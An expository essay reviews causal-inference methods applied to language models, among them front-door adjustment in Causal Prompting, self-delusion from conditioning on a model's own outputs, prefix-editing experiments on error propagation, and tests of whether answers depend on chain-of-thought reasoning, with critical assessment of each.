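Backdoor adjustment needs a record of the confounder. In *Causal Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a confounder that they regard as impossible to record. Language models do worse on questions altered so that familiar cues become misleading, and the researchers attribute this to associations the models absorbed from their training text. They represent the source of this bias as a hidden variable, U, which affects both the prompt, X, and the answer, A. In this model, X ← U → A is a backdoor path that analysts cannot block by adjustment, because U is not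 recorded.

Their solution uses the chain of thought, R, which is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Pearl's front-door adjustment can recover the effect of X on A without any data on U if R meets three conditions, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, set out for this setting:

- Every directed path from the prompt to the answer passes through the chain.
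- No backdoor path between the prompt and the chain is open.
- The prompt blocks every backdoor path between the chain and the answer.

The graph that Zhang and colleagues assume has the arrows X → R → A, X ← U and U → A, and no others. The derivation then has three steps. Because the prompt acts on the answer only through the chain, its effect is the effect of the prompt on the chain combined with the effect of the chain on the answer:

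P(A | do(X = x)) = Σ_r P(r | do(X = x)) P(A | do(R = r))

The only backdoor path from the prompt to the chain is X ← U → A ← R. The answer is a collider on it and so blocks it, which means that intervening on the prompt gives the same chains as observing it:

P(r | do(X = x)) = P(r | x)

Between the chain and the answer there is one backdoor path, R ← X ← U → A. It runs through the prompt, which the analyst does have, so ordinary backdoor adjustment applies:

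P(A | do(R = r)) = Σ_x′ P(A | r, x′) P(x′)

Substituting the last two lines into the first gives the front-door formula:

P(A | do(X = x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) Σ_x′ P(A | r, x′) P(x′)

U does not appear on the right-hand side. Here x is the prompt of interest, while x′ runs over all prompts. The inner sum pairs each chain with every prompt, weighted by how common the prompt is, so that the chain no longer carries information about U.

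### From the formula to a prompting method

Neither factor is easy to compute for a real model, because there are too many possible chains to list and commercial services often withhold their models' probabilities. To estimate P(r | x), Zhang and colleagues have the model write 40 chains for the same prompt. They train a smaller language model to recognise chains with similar content, use it to turn each chain into a list of numbers, and sort the lists into eight groups with a clustering program. The chain nearest the centre of each group represents the group, and the group's share of the 40 chains serves as its probability.

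The second factor, P(A | do(r)), requires an average over all prompts, which cannot be computed in practice. Zhang and colleagues instead use a few examples chosen for each representative chain. They search a training set for questions on which the model's wrong reasoning resembled that chain, and put one to three of them in a new prompt, each with a wrong and a correct chain. The model also receives the original question and the representative chain, and it writes an improved chain and an answer ten times. The share of the ten runs that reach a given answer estimates P(A | do(r)). Zhang and colleagues multiply this share by the group's probability and sum over the eight groups to get the final vote.

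One worked example comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A merchant wants the larger profit from buying either $5,000 of jewellery, which will gain 2.5%, or $8,000 of gadgets, which will gain 1.2%. The right answer is $125. Of the first 40 chains, 19 ended with $96 and 18 with $125, so an ordinary majority vote gave the wrong answer. After the full procedure, $125 had a weight of 0.755 and $96 a weight of 0.1725.

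Most of that reversal happened before the model revised anything. The representative chains that end in $125 stand for groups with a total weight of 0.825, and those that end in $96 stand for groups with only 0.175, even though $96 had nearly half of the original votes. Some groups must therefore contain chains that disagree with their representative about the answer, so in this case the right answer won mainly because of which chains were chosen as representatives.

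The table compares the method with the strongest baseline, self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over 40 chains. The figures are percentages of correct answers, or of exact matches for HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. All three models are now several generations old.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.9 → 36.5 | 82.4 → 88.0 | 80.2 → 85.4 |
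| MATH (algebra) | 6.3 → 8.8 | 56.6 → 62.8 | 58.4 → 70.2 |
| HotpotQA | 49.3 → 52.2 | 52.7 → 58.5 | 41.6 → 58.2 |
| MuSiQue | 31.2 → 34.7 | 41.4 → 48.1 | 46.3 → 50.1 |
| Sentiment analysis | 53.7 → 67.6 | 75.9 → 79.1 | 74.6 → 80.1 |
| Natural language inference | 33.6 → 50.8 | 65.2 → 68.0 | 66.9 → 71.9 |
| Fact verification | 72.2 → 81.1 | 83.9 → 86.7 | 82.7 → 86.5 |

The method improved accuracy in all 21 comparisons, but it also uses more computation because it generates 80 revised answers in addition to the original 40 chains. To check whether the extra computation explained the improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran self-consistency on Llama 3 with up to 100 votes. They report that their method still did better when both used the same amount of computation.

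### Whether the graph fits a language model

The first condition for front-door adjustment conflicts with how these models work. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the answer's tokens attend directly to the prompt as well as to the chain of thought, so the graph needs an arrow from X to A that bypasses the mediator. Zhang and colleagues, who assume the condition holds, cite evidence against it themselves: a model's answer sometimes does not depend on its written reasoning. If that is why the answers are biased, the chain can't carry the prompt's whole effect.

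The two-token refund model shows how much this can matter, because it has a direct arrow and its true effects are known. The mediator here is the opening word. Averaged over the two prompts, "refund" has probability 0.50 after "Unfortunately" and 0.30 after another opening. The front-door formula then gives 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46 for a complaint and 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.34 for a neutral note, an effect of 0.12. The true total effect is 0.52. The formula's result equals the indirect effect and omits the direct effect of 0.40.

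The question's direct influence on the answer may be small for some models and tasks, and experiments that edit the chain of thought can measure it. An engineer could also remove this influence by deleting the question before the model writes its answer, leaving only the chain. Causal Prompting keeps the question in place at that stage.

The second and third conditions require that U does not affect the chain. But the same network writes both the chain and the answer, so training that biases one probably biases the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that U may well affect R, and that other hidden variables may confound each link. They leave these arrows out to keep the problem tractable, and justify this by observing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step. The merchant example doesn't fit that justification very well. In the chains that end with $96,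 the model writes that the merchant should choose the option with the higher final value, and $96 follows from that mistake, so the error is already in R. When the model received these chains again in the second stage, it repeated $96 in 18 of 20 runs, so here the chain seems to carry both the effect and the bias.

A more basic objection is that an analyst who types a prompt sets it from outside, which removes the arrow from U to X. P(A | do(X = x)) then equals P(A | x), as in the triangle, and repeated runs estimate it directly. For the merchant's question, with the same model and settings, the interventional probability of $96 is about 19 out of 40, so a procedure that returns 0.17 does not give a better estimate of it.

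As with Bynum and Cho's generated data, the training text is constant within a single trained model, so it can't make prompts and answers correlate. This holds even though prompts and training text surely have common origins, since people write both. The training text would vary if an analyst pooled answers from several models, and users might choose different models for different kinds of question. It would then be enough to record which model produced each answer and adjust for that.

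The best reply is that Zhang and colleagues have a different aim. They want models to give "more causal, faithful and unbiased" answers, which means correcting the raw distribution P(A | x). On this view, U belongs to the world that produced the training text. The circumstances in which people wrote affected both their questions and their answers, so the two were correlated for reasons unrelated to the content of the question. A model trained to continue such text learns the correlation. Zhang and colleagues want the answer that would remain if those circumstances had no influence, and running the model on a prompt does not give that answer.

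This aim is coherent and avoids the objection about the arrow into the prompt. It also changes what the other conditions mean, because they would now have to hold for the people who wrote the training text. Those people's answers would have to depend on the question only through reasoning that they wrote down, but most writers don't show any of their reasoning.

Calling this bias confounding raises a further difficulty. Suppose a model learns from reviews that praise for a laptop's screen tends to accompany praise for its battery, and then misjudges a sentence that praises the screen and criticises the battery. The two opinions may only have been correlated in the training text, but in the trained model the praise for the screen affects the verdict on the battery, because deleting it would change that verdict. Adjusting for confounding removes only correlations that are not effects, so it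 would leave this influence in place. Removing the influence of the irrelevant words means changing the model's behaviour, whereas an accurate estimate of the prompt's effect on the output only describes the fault.

Li and colleagues revise the method in two ways. They replace the chain of thought with a shorter sketch of the reasoning, to save tokens, and they use a different formula for tasks that come with background documents. These documents, E, influence both the question and the reasoning, which opens a backdoor path between them and violates the second condition. Li and colleagues therefore use a conditional version of front-door adjustment, which makes the same calculation for each value of E and averages the results. A small classifier selects the formula for each question. They report higher accuracy than existing prompting methods, with fewer tokens.

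Their derivation, however, treats the question as a constant and drops the average over questions. That average was what removed the influence of U. If the question in the second factor is always the question at hand, q, the standard formula becomes

Σ_r P(r | q) P(A | r, q) = P(A | q)

by the ordinary rules of probability, and the supposedly debiased answer is the one the model would have given anyway. The conditional version reduces in the same way to ordinary backdoor adjustment for the documents. As in Causal Prompting, the program in practice changes the examples in the prompt before it asks for the final answer, so its output does differ from the model's ordinary output. The formula does not account for the difference.

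### What the accuracy gains support

Causal Prompting raised accuracy with all three models and across very different tasks, and that finding does not depend on any causal graph. The graph would gain support only if it predicted something that a simpler explanation does not. One simpler explanation is that the method gives the model a second attempt and worked examples of how to correct similar mistakes, neither of which self-consistency includes.

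The formula averages over prompts, weighting each by how common it is. Examples drawn at random from the training set come closer to that average than examples chosen for their resemblance to the chain. When Zhang and colleagues tested random examples with Llama 3, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 53.0% on MATH and by between about 0.7 and 1.8 points on the other three benchmarks. The version further from the formula was therefore more accurate. The second stage also departs from the formula by having the model rewrite the chain, whereas do(R = r) means holding the chain fixed.

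Zhang and colleagues apply the method only to questions on which the first 40 answers fall short of a chosen level of agreement. When they applied it to every question in the sentiment, inference and fact-verification tasks with Llama 3, accuracy dropped markedly. They explain that the wrong and correct chains in the examples usually carry opposite labels, which can lead the model to abandon a right answer. The drop is much easier to explain as a side effect of showing corrections than as a property of an unbiased estimate. The table gives accuracies at the best level of agreement for each model and benchmark, which favours the method because self-consistency has no such setting.

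The best evidence for the researchers' account comes from altered test questions, in which a misleading cue points to the wrong answer. If the method removes bias, it should help more on these than on the originals. It did so in seven of nine comparisons, the exceptions being inference and fact verification with Llama 2. For sentiment analysis with the same model, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 64.7% on altered questions and fell slightly, from 75.2% to 73.0%, on the originals. This suggests that the method reduces reliance on misleading cues, at least in sentiment analysis. But accuracy was lower on the altered questions to begin with, so a method that corrected mistakes of any kind would also have had more to correct there.

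A stricter test would introduce the bias deliberately. Researchers could train one copy of a model on text in which an irrelevant cue predicts the answer, and another on the same text with the cue assigned at random. The second copy would answer without this bias, so a method that correctly adjusts for U should bring the first copy's answer probabilities close to the second's, including on questions the second copy gets wrong.

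## When a model treats its own output as evidence

People's words can reveal things they know but don't write down. A model trained on their text learns to infer these things, but the inferences fail when the model wrote the words itself. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that answers a question about a research paper without knowing who wrote it, and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually have some basis for it, so once the name is in the prefix, the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace this kind of error to confusing observing with intervening, and argue that a model's own output should count as an intervention.

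### Two boxes and a hidden variable

In Ortega and colleagues' smallest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew. In these records, "prize" always follows both "I open box 1" and "I open box 2", so the model learns that a prize follows either choice with probability 1.

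This perfectly predicts what happens to the expert. Now suppose the model chooses a box without knowing where the prize is. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks each with probability 0.5, and it wins half the time. But after it has written "I open box 1", it still gives "prize" a probability of 1.

The causal graph has three variables: the location of the prize (θ), the choice of box (A) and the contents of the opened box (O). Location affects both the expert's choice and the contents, and the choice also affects the contents. The path A ← θ → O is therefore a backdoor path, and the location is a confounder that the records don't contain. Conditioning on the choice of box 1 gives

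P(prize | A = 1) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, A = 1) P(θ | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

When the model chooses, the arrow from location to choice disappears, because only sampling noise decides between the boxes. Backdoor adjustment gives

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, A = 1) P(θ) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The two calculations differ only in the weights. The first uses the choice as evidence about the location, while the second leaves the location as uncertain as before.

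The records can't show which calculation is right. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice came first and determined where the prize was, the correct probability after an intervention would be 1. Some generated text also determines the facts it describes. If a model writing a story makes its heroine left-handed, the rest of the story should be consistent with that. But a guess about who wrote a real paper doesn't change who wrote it.

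### A series of choices

The error can grow when a model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulate a player choosing among five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The player imitates this expert without knowing which machine is best.

Suppose the player tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any given rival, should fall to a third of what they were. But a player that conditions on its own choice also counts that choice as evidence. The expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, so the player multiplies the odds by 6 as well as by 1/3, and they double after the loss. After a win, they rise by a factor of 18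 instead of 3. The player therefore becomes more confident in whichever machine it has just played, whether it wins or loses.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three players that conditioned on their own choices spent most of their rounds on a wrong machine, and one of them won only five times. By the end, all three players that treated their choices as interventions were playing the best machine almost every time. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the two methods differ.

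### Effects on the model and truth about the world

This argument is compatible with the two-token refund model, in which forcing an opening and observing it gave the same result once the prompt was fixed, because the two results concern different graphs. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* uses a structural causal model that computes the next token from the preceding text, the language model and noise, so the location of the prize is not an input. A single forward pass, the computation that turns a text into a next-token distribution, therefore gives the exact effect of a prefix on the model's prediction. Whether that prediction is right about the boxes depends on the other graph, which describes the expert and the prize.

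The table shows both effects for the statement that the prize is in box 1.

| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | After "I open box 1" | After "I open box 2" | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the trained model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In reality, when the model chose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An attribution method that reports a large effect of the prefix is correct about the model, and an engineer who wants to know why the model wrote that the prize was in box 1 should look there. But the size of the effect does not measure how much evidence the prefix provides. Further measurements of the model's response could not show that the prediction is wrong, because that requires knowing how the choice was made and how the prize was placed. The hidden variable that Zhang and colleagues used to justify front-door adjustment is also part of the process that produced the training text,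 and it does not change what a forward pass shows about the model either.

Ortega and colleagues extend the example to a conversation in which a user supplies the words x₁ and x₃ and the model supplies x₂ between them. Let θ stand for whatever the writers of the training text knew, intended or felt but did not express. If the model's word counts as an intervention, the probability of θ is proportional to

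P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

Ordinary conditioning multiplies this by P(x₂ | θ, x₁), which treats the model's word as evidence about θ. The user's reply is evidence under either calculation. The paper illustrates the error with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps bringing up cheeseburgers although the customer has said twice that the menu is tacos.

Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning on the model's own actions does no harm when there is no hidden confounder. If the prompt gives the prize's location, the choice of box adds no information about it, and both calculations give the same result. Even with a hidden confounder, the difference is small if the user's text reveals most of what the writer would have known. The argument also applies only to facts the model lacks, not to results it can work out. If a model correctly calculates that 17 × 24 is 408, later text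 can rely on that result even though no person supplied it.

### Changing the training

Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available during training. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and then samples an action of its own, which enters the history. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training penalty depends on the probability the model gave to that action rather than to its own. The paper calls this counterfactual teaching. For observations, such as the contents of a box, the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to what was actually observed, which the paper calls factual teaching.

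In the two-box example, a model trained this way picks a box at random and finds a prize half the time, so it learns to predict "prize" with probability 0.5. If it finds a frog in box 1 and may choose again, the expert would open box 2, so the model learns to use the frog as evidence. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model learns the probabilities that result from treating all its past actions as interventions. Its forward pass then predicts both the boxes and itself correctly.

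A chat model would have to learn every token in two forms, because the same word is an observation when the user writes it and an action when the model writes it. For three tokens with two possible values each, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64.

Records of an expert's past behaviour are not enough for this training. Once the model chooses differently from the expert, the record no longer shows what would have followed. Another record that begins with the model's choice may come from a case where the prize was in the other box, and collecting more records doesn't solve this. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from records alone as an open problem.

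Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own actions and their real results, a remedy that needs no expert. They tested it on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the secret code were the same in every game and five were random. A small transformer learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it learned that flipping the last switches opens the lock. Their delusion measure compares the model's predicted chance of success with the true chance and is zero when they agree. Retraining on the model's own attempts, with failures marked as failures, reduced this measure from 1.39 to 0.18.

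The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. It still had no information about the random settings, but its predictions of success had become much more accurate. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training assistants on their own outputs with human feedback may reduce such delusions in the same way. Their experiments used only small models and artificial games, leaving full-scale language models to future work.

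### Editing a model's earlier answers

Whether earlier errors cause later ones depends on how the model responds to them, so an experimenter can find out by editing the prefix. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* describes an experiment that corrected some earlier answers and corrupted others. The prompt contains a DNA sequence, and the model must replace each base with its partner, A with T and C with G. Although the task is simple, models performed surprisingly poorly on long sequences, with an average precision of 37.8%.

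For each combination of model, sequence and position, the experimenters left the prompt unchanged, edited the items before that position and checked whether the model then got the next item right. When they corrupted an item, they replaced it with a random wrong one. The analysis covers 51,260 rows, with 4,910 unedited baselines. The paper benchmarks 55 models, from 0.5 billion to 358 billion parameters where the size is known, but it does not specify which of them were used in this experiment.

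The experimenters measured the effects of the share of correct items in the whole prefix and the share among the last ten. The slope in the table is the change in the probability that the next item is correct when the share rises from 0 to 1. The last two columns give average changes for edits that raised or lowered the share.

| Share of correct items | Adjusted for the other share | Slope | Average after corrections | Average after corruptions |
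|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | No | 0.42 | +0.117 | −0.231 |
| Whole prefix | Yes | 0.37 | +0.083 | −0.214 |
| Last ten items | No | 0.29 | +0.063 | −0.238 |
| Last ten items | Yes | 0.19 | +0.025 | −0.164 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these effects. All four have p-values below 0.001, but the researchers warn that such p-values overstate the certainty because many rows share the same model, sequence and position.

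They conclude that the correctness of the whole prefix matters more than that of the last ten items. This is true of the share of correct items in each, but not of single items. In a prefix of 50 items, one item makes up 2% of the whole but 10% of the last ten. By the adjusted slopes, correcting one of the last ten items would raise the probability by about 0.026, compared with about 0.007 for an earlier item.

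Inserting errors hurt more than correcting them helped. The kind of error inserted may partly explain the difference. The experimenters note that their edits were spread evenly across positions and possible wrong values, while natural errors vary in type and location and so could have different effects.

The experimenters adjusted for the length of the answer but did not set it. The predicted probability of a correct item fell by 0.43 over the range of lengths, and 95% of this fall occurred within the first 66.6 items (95% confidence interval 53.8 to 71.6). Their own curves cast doubt on their view that length is a limited burden and the correctness of the prefix is the main driver of later errors. At the start of an answer, the predicted probability is 0.92 with a wholly correct prefix and 0.25 with a wholly wrong one. At the longest lengths, it is only about 0.23 even with a wholly correct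 prefix, so the drop associated with length is as large as the drop associated with a wholly wrong prefix.

The edits show that earlier errors cause later ones on this task, since the prompt and the model stayed the same while the earlier answers changed. They also suggest that the effect is smaller than it appears in raw logs. In unedited answers pooled across tasks, later correctness fell to about 50% when 15% of earlier items were wrong. The slope of 0.42 from the edits implies a drop of only about 6 percentage points for a change of that size. The comparison is rough, because the edits covered one task and the response is not linear. But confounding would produce a difference in this direction, because a sequence that is hard for a model leads to errors both early and late.

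### Why errors lead to more errors

The DNA task is a poor test of Ortega and colleagues' mechanism because the prompt contains everything needed to answer every item, so no expert knew a fact that the model lacks. On their account, a model that predicted perfectly from the prompt would lose nothing by conditioning on its earlier answers.

The result fits their graph if the hidden variable is the writer's carefulness. A person who has made ten copying mistakes is probably careless and will make more, so a model trained on human text may predict further mistakes after a faulty prefix. Mistakes that an experimenter inserted are not evidence of carelessness, so a model that treated them as interventions would not make this inference. The experiment is compatible with this explanation, but also with simpler ones. For example, a model may use its recent output to find its place in the DNA sequence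 and lose that place when the output is wrong.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in a different task. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

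Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Length alone therefore hardly affected these largest models, but errors still reduced their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards the most likely continuation of a text, and relate it to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input. Here too, the prompt supplied all the necessary facts, so the result can be explained without a hidden confounder.

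Qwen3 models that write out private reasoning before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task correctly instead of continuing the pattern, or that earlier turns may have had less influence because their reasoning was left out of the input. Removing the earlier history also reduced the effect in models without such reasoning, which supports the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first.

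*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* reports, by contrast, that reasoning models are no more resistant to their earlier mistakes than other models. But that comparison uses unedited answers, so differences in question difficulty could explain the pattern.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the input. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts contained errors structurally similar to the old ones. Neither external feedback nor successful self-checking eliminated the effect. If the models were only treating the failed attempts as evidence about the answer, they should recover once they have identified those attempts as wrong. The effect persisted, and the new errors resembled the old ones, which suggests that the models were continuing a pattern.

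## Reasoning text as the prefix

When a model begins its answer, its chain of thought is part of the prefix, but the answer can also draw on the prompt directly. A model could therefore write a sound derivation and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it. Readers tend to assume that the chain of thought produced the answer, and front-door adjustment relies on a similar assumption. Experimenters test this assumption by changing the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

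### Four causal structures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested the instruction and the chain of thought separately. By instruction they mean the description of the task, any worked examples and the phrasing of the question. They changed one while holding the other constant, which gives two effects:

- effect of the chain of thought = E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z)
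- effect of the instruction = E(Y | X, do(Z)) − E(Y | X)

Here Z is the instruction, X is the chain of thought, and Y is the answer. In the experiments, Y records whether the answer is correct, so each effect is a change in accuracy. The instruction's effect is direct because the reasoning stays fixed.

To change the chain of thought, the researchers either supplied a correct solution, which four of their six tasks include, or damaged the model's own. In mathematics they replaced the numbers with random ones, and in logic they negated the last third of the statements. To change the instruction, they had GPT-4 reword it, or they added "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer. An arrow counts as present if one of these changes shifts accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.01). The results sort each pair of model and task into one of four structures:

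- **Causal chain:** the instruction affects the reasoning, and only the reasoning affects the answer.
- **Common cause:** the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer.
- **Full connection:** the instruction and the reasoning both affect the answer.
- **Isolation:** neither affects the answer.

The six tasks were addition, multiplication, the GSM8K word problems and three sets of logic questions (ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA). With four models, this made 24 model-task pairs.

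| Structure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 17% |
| Common cause | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 21% |
| Full connection | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 42% |
| Isolation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 21% |

These models are several generations old and, unlike later models, were not trained to reason at length before answering.

GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K clearly fit a causal chain. Its accuracy was 0.742 with its own reasoning, 1.000 with correct reasoning and 0.018 with damaged reasoning, and changing the instruction made almost no difference. Its results on addition fit a common cause. Damaging its reasoning lowered accuracy only from 0.782 to 0.764, while a wrong suggestion in the instruction lowered it to 0.228.

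The addition result doesn't establish that the model ignored its own working. The addition problem was still in the prompt, and a model that can add two numbers unaided doesn't need the written steps. An unchanged answer after an edit may show only that the steps were redundant, not that the model made no use of them when they were intact. Redundancy is a poor explanation for another result, because GPT-3.5 had room to improve on the 78% or so of sums it got right with its own reasoning, yet it got only 76.8% right when given a correct worked solution. More than 60% of its incorrect derivations were also followed by a correct answer.

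The classification into four structures is less certain than the individual effects. A wrong suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on 204 FOLIO questions and by 1.7 points on 600 ProofWriter questions, but only the ProofWriter drop was significant, because that dataset had more questions. FOLIO therefore counts as a causal chain. The significance test also compares how many answers change from right to wrong with how many change from wrong to right, so it cannot detect changes that cancel out. Some of the cases of isolation may be effects too small or too mixed to detect.

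In 15 of the 24 pairs, the instruction affected the answer directly, which violates the first condition for front-door adjustment. The four causal chains don't establish that the condition holds, because Bao and colleagues kept the question constant and changed only the text around it. The content of the question could still have affected the answer without passing through the reasoning.

Worked examples in the prompt seemed to strengthen the effect of the chain of thought. With two examples, the average effect of GPT-3.5's chain of thought rose from 0.208 to 0.251, and the effect of the instruction fell from 0.122 to 0.059. In Mistral-7B, training on instructions lowered the effect of the chain of thought from 0.204 to 0.179, and subsequent training on human preferences lowered it to 0.138.

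### Keeping the later text or writing it again

An experimenter who edits a single step has to decide what happens to the steps after it. Suppose a model reasons, "6 + 7 = 13. Doubling 13 gives 26," and the experimenter changes the first sentence to "6 + 7 = 12". If the second sentence is left unchanged, the model will probably still answer 26. Keeping the second sentence fixed measures the first sentence's direct effect on the answer. That effect may be close to zero even though the original calculation depended entirely on the first sentence, because the second sentence already contains the 13.

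If the model instead regenerates everything after the edit, the experiment measures the total effect. The model may continue "Doubling 12 gives 24" and answer 24, or it may write "Wait, 6 + 7 is 13" and answer 26. In the second case, the answer stays the same because the model corrected the error, and the answer may depend on that correction.

The experimenter also chooses how to produce the new sentence, either writing it by hand or having the model resample the step and keeping a version with a different meaning. Resampling normally regenerates the later text too, but a handwritten sentence can be followed by either the original later text or regenerated text.

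### Necessary and sufficient steps

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt three of Pearl's probabilities to reasoning. Let q be the question, y the correct answer, A the model's answer, S the whole chain and sₜ one of its steps. S̄ is some other chain, and s̄ₜ is a faulty version of sₜ.

- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(A_do(S) = y | A ≠ y, S̄, q). Given that S̄ led to a wrong answer, this is the probability that S would have led to the right one.
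- Probability of necessity: PN = P(A_do(S′) ≠ y | A = y, S, q). Given that S led to the right answer, this is the probability that the altered chain S′ would have led to a wrong one.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(A_S = y, A_S′ ≠ y). This is the probability that S leads to the right answer and S′ to a wrong one.

The altered chain S′ consists of the original steps before sₜ, the faulty step s̄ₜ, and the new steps that a model generates after it. These definitions therefore concern the total effect of a step.

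PNS depends on two outcomes for the same generation, only one of which can happen. In the two-token refund model, "refund" follows a complaint with probability 0.7 if the opening is "Unfortunately" and 0.5 if it is something else. Those figures don't determine PNS, which is the share of replies that would contain "refund" after "Unfortunately" but not after another opening. It could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. It is 0.2 if every reply that would contain "refund" after another opening would also contain it after "Unfortunately", and 0.5 if every reply that would lack "refund" after another opening would contain it after "Unfortunately".

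The uncertainty disappears if one outcome is certain. Yu and colleagues prove that if the intact chain always leads to the right answer, then

PNS = 1 − P(A = y | do(S′), q)

They estimate this by generating k altered chains, having a model score each one, and subtracting the average score from 1. The score covers the coherence of the reasoning as well as the answer. They assume that the intact chain always succeeds if it gives the right answer once. One run is weak evidence for that, although the answer probably varies little after a complete derivation.

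To stop the model from restoring the removed step, the regenerated text must differ in meaning from that step and from everything that followed it in the original. The step's score therefore also includes credit for the steps that came after it. For example, a brief opening remark could appear necessary because the rule also excludes the calculation that followed it.

Yu and colleagues delete steps with low scores. In GSM8K solutions by Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, this reduced the average number of steps from 8.1 to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90.0% to 97.0%. The program receives the correct answer as an input, so the higher accuracy does not show how the model would do unaided. They also trained small models on 1,229 chains pruned in this way. On a set of 500 competition problems, this training reduced the average number of steps used by a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 77.2 to 33.1 and raised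 its accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training the model on unpruned chains instead gave 54.7 steps and 81.6% accuracy. Many of the deleted steps were evidently unnecessary, but the model may still have relied on them in the original solutions.

### Average causal effect and causal sensitivity

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, define an average causal effect for the link between a step and the earlier steps it depends on. One part of it concerns the answer:

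γₐ = E[ (aᵢ | Q, do(pᵢ)) − (aᵢ | Q, pᵢ) ]

Here Q is the question with its instruction, pᵢ stands for the earlier steps, and aᵢ is the answer reached at step i. A second part, γₗ, has the same form but uses the text of step i instead of the answer. The overall effect is a weighted sum, αγₐ + βγₗ, with α + β = 1.

Taken literally, the formula compares setting the earlier steps to given values with observing the same values. Fu and colleagues also assume that, given the question and instruction, nothing confounds these steps. Under that assumption the two terms are equal, as they were for the opening word once the prompt was fixed, so the effect is always zero.

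Fu and colleagues report nonzero values because they ask a language model to rate the impact of the earlier steps from 0 to 100 instead of using the formula. They don't change any step to see how the later text changes. If the rating is too low, a model rewrites the step until the rating passes a threshold. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 19.7% of a set of Olympiad problems with ordinary reasoning, 49.9% with solutions from a dataset in which half the solutions contain errors, and 63.4% with the rewritten solutions. The rewriting may well be useful, but the rating is only a model's estimate of a causal effect.

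Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, does change the reasoning. A program reverses the logic of the first step, and an agent based on GPT-4o then writes the later steps and the answer afresh. The sensitivity score is

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

where a is the original answer, a* is the new one, and S is their similarity from 0 to 1 as judged by another model. A violation is a case in which the edit was substantial but the two answers remained very similar.

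| Type of question | Average sensitivity | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

The sample size is unclear. Khanzadeh describes a dataset of 500 queries but also an audit of 30 traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. Groups within a sample of 30 could not yield both 92% and 96%.

Khanzadeh interprets the violations as "Reasoning Theater", in which the model takes its answer from memory and the reasoning has no influence. In one case, the edited step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer as before. But Khanzadeh also reports that agents often noticed the contradiction in later steps and returned to their original view. A person who corrected a false premise in their notes would also reach the same conclusion as before, and the correction would be part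 of their reasoning. The experiment shows that the false step had little total effect, but testing whether the answer depended on the later steps would require changing the corrections as well.

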